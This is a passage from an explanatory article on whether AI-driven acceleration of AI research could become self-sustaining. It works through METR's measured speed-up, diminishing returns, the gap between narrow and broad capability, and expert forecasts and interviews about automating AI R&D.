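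### Twice as fast without sustaining itself

METR's doubling is compatible with the 9% estimate. METR measured how fast Anthropic was moving while its staff, computers and models were all growing. The test concerns what would happen to that speed if only the models kept improving.

Suppose a company's algorithms are improving at twice the old rate of one tripling a year, and it then stops hiring and adding computers. By the time the algorithms are twice as good, the models have gained 4.5 points. At 9% a point, that makes research about 48% more productive, but the next percentage gain takes twice as much effort, so the speed falls from 2 times the old rate to about 1.5 times. After another doubling it is 1.1 times, and after a third 0.8. The company is back to its old pace in about a year. If each point added 17% instead (the paper's 15%, compounded like the 9%), the speed would stay at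 2 times the old rate, and with anything higher it would rise.

In practice, companies keep adding staff and chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the leading AI companies have been doubling or tripling their staff each year, and that the world's stock of AI chips is more than tripling each year. With inputs growing that fast, AI can make progress much faster for years without the process ever becoming self-sustaining. People living through those years might find it hard to tell this apart from self-sustaining progress.

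This makes extrapolation risky. Cotra wrote that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR's finding that no bottleneck is in sight makes that possibility harder to dismiss, but we can't tell from one measured doubling whether the next will take more or less time.

### Narrow and broad capability

METR's estimate covers "well-specified tasks", which a program or another model can grade automatically, such as writing code that passes its tests. METR said progress might not have sped up as much on messier work, such as deciding which product a company should build.

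Cunningham and colleagues' model separates *narrow* capability, which helps to find better algorithms, from *broad* capability, which makes AI useful in the wider economy. Only narrow capability has to improve for the model's core loop to continue, so AI research could accelerate while most other work saw little benefit.

For this to happen, each improvement in algorithms would have to add less to broad capability than the last. Suppose every doubling of efficiency adds 10 points to a model's score on a test of speeding up code, but on a test of managing a hospital ward, the doublings add 10 points, then 5, then 2.5, and so on. The hospital score would never rise by more than 20 points, however quickly the doublings happened. A shortage of training data could have this effect, since a company can generate unlimited coding problems with checkable answers but not unlimited records of well-run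 wards.

Cunningham and colleagues think self-sustaining acceleration is more likely in narrow than in broad capability in the near term. They expect the gains to be concentrated in software, games, mathematics and similar fields. They cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. This result is consistent with a gap between narrow and broad capability, but it is weak evidence about what the models could do because firms are also slow to adopt new tools.

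The gap might also close suddenly. A system working only to raise benchmark scores could discover a way for models to learn new jobs from a few examples, which would turn narrow progress into broad progress. The intelligence explosion Good described would require some discovery like this, because his machine outdoes people at *every* intellectual activity.

### What AI researchers expect

Forecasters mostly did not expect the acceleration. In a small METR study in August 2025, AI experts gave a median chance of 20% that growth in effective compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would become three times as fast by 2029. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events, gave 8%. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up at Anthropic. But in May 2026 Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, gave a 60% chance that an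 AI system could build its own successor without help by the end of 2028.

Severin Field, Raymond Douglas and David Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), asking for reasons as well as numbers. The researchers worked at companies including Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and at universities including Berkeley, Princeton and Stanford. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

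The researchers interviewed broadly agreed that AI would go from being an assistant to developing AI by itself, but disagreed about what would happen next and when. Those at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading companies. Company researchers see unreleased models and internal data, so they may know more. They have also chosen to work on the technology and often own shares in their companies, which could make them more inclined to expect explosive growth. The interviews covered only 25 people, who were not chosen at random, so the results are better evidence of which arguments researchers find convincing than of how many researchers hold each view.

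Seventeen of the 25 thought that companies or governments would increasingly keep the systems best at coding and research for their own use. Almost all of them favoured rules requiring more openness, but they disagreed about fixed limits on what companies may build.
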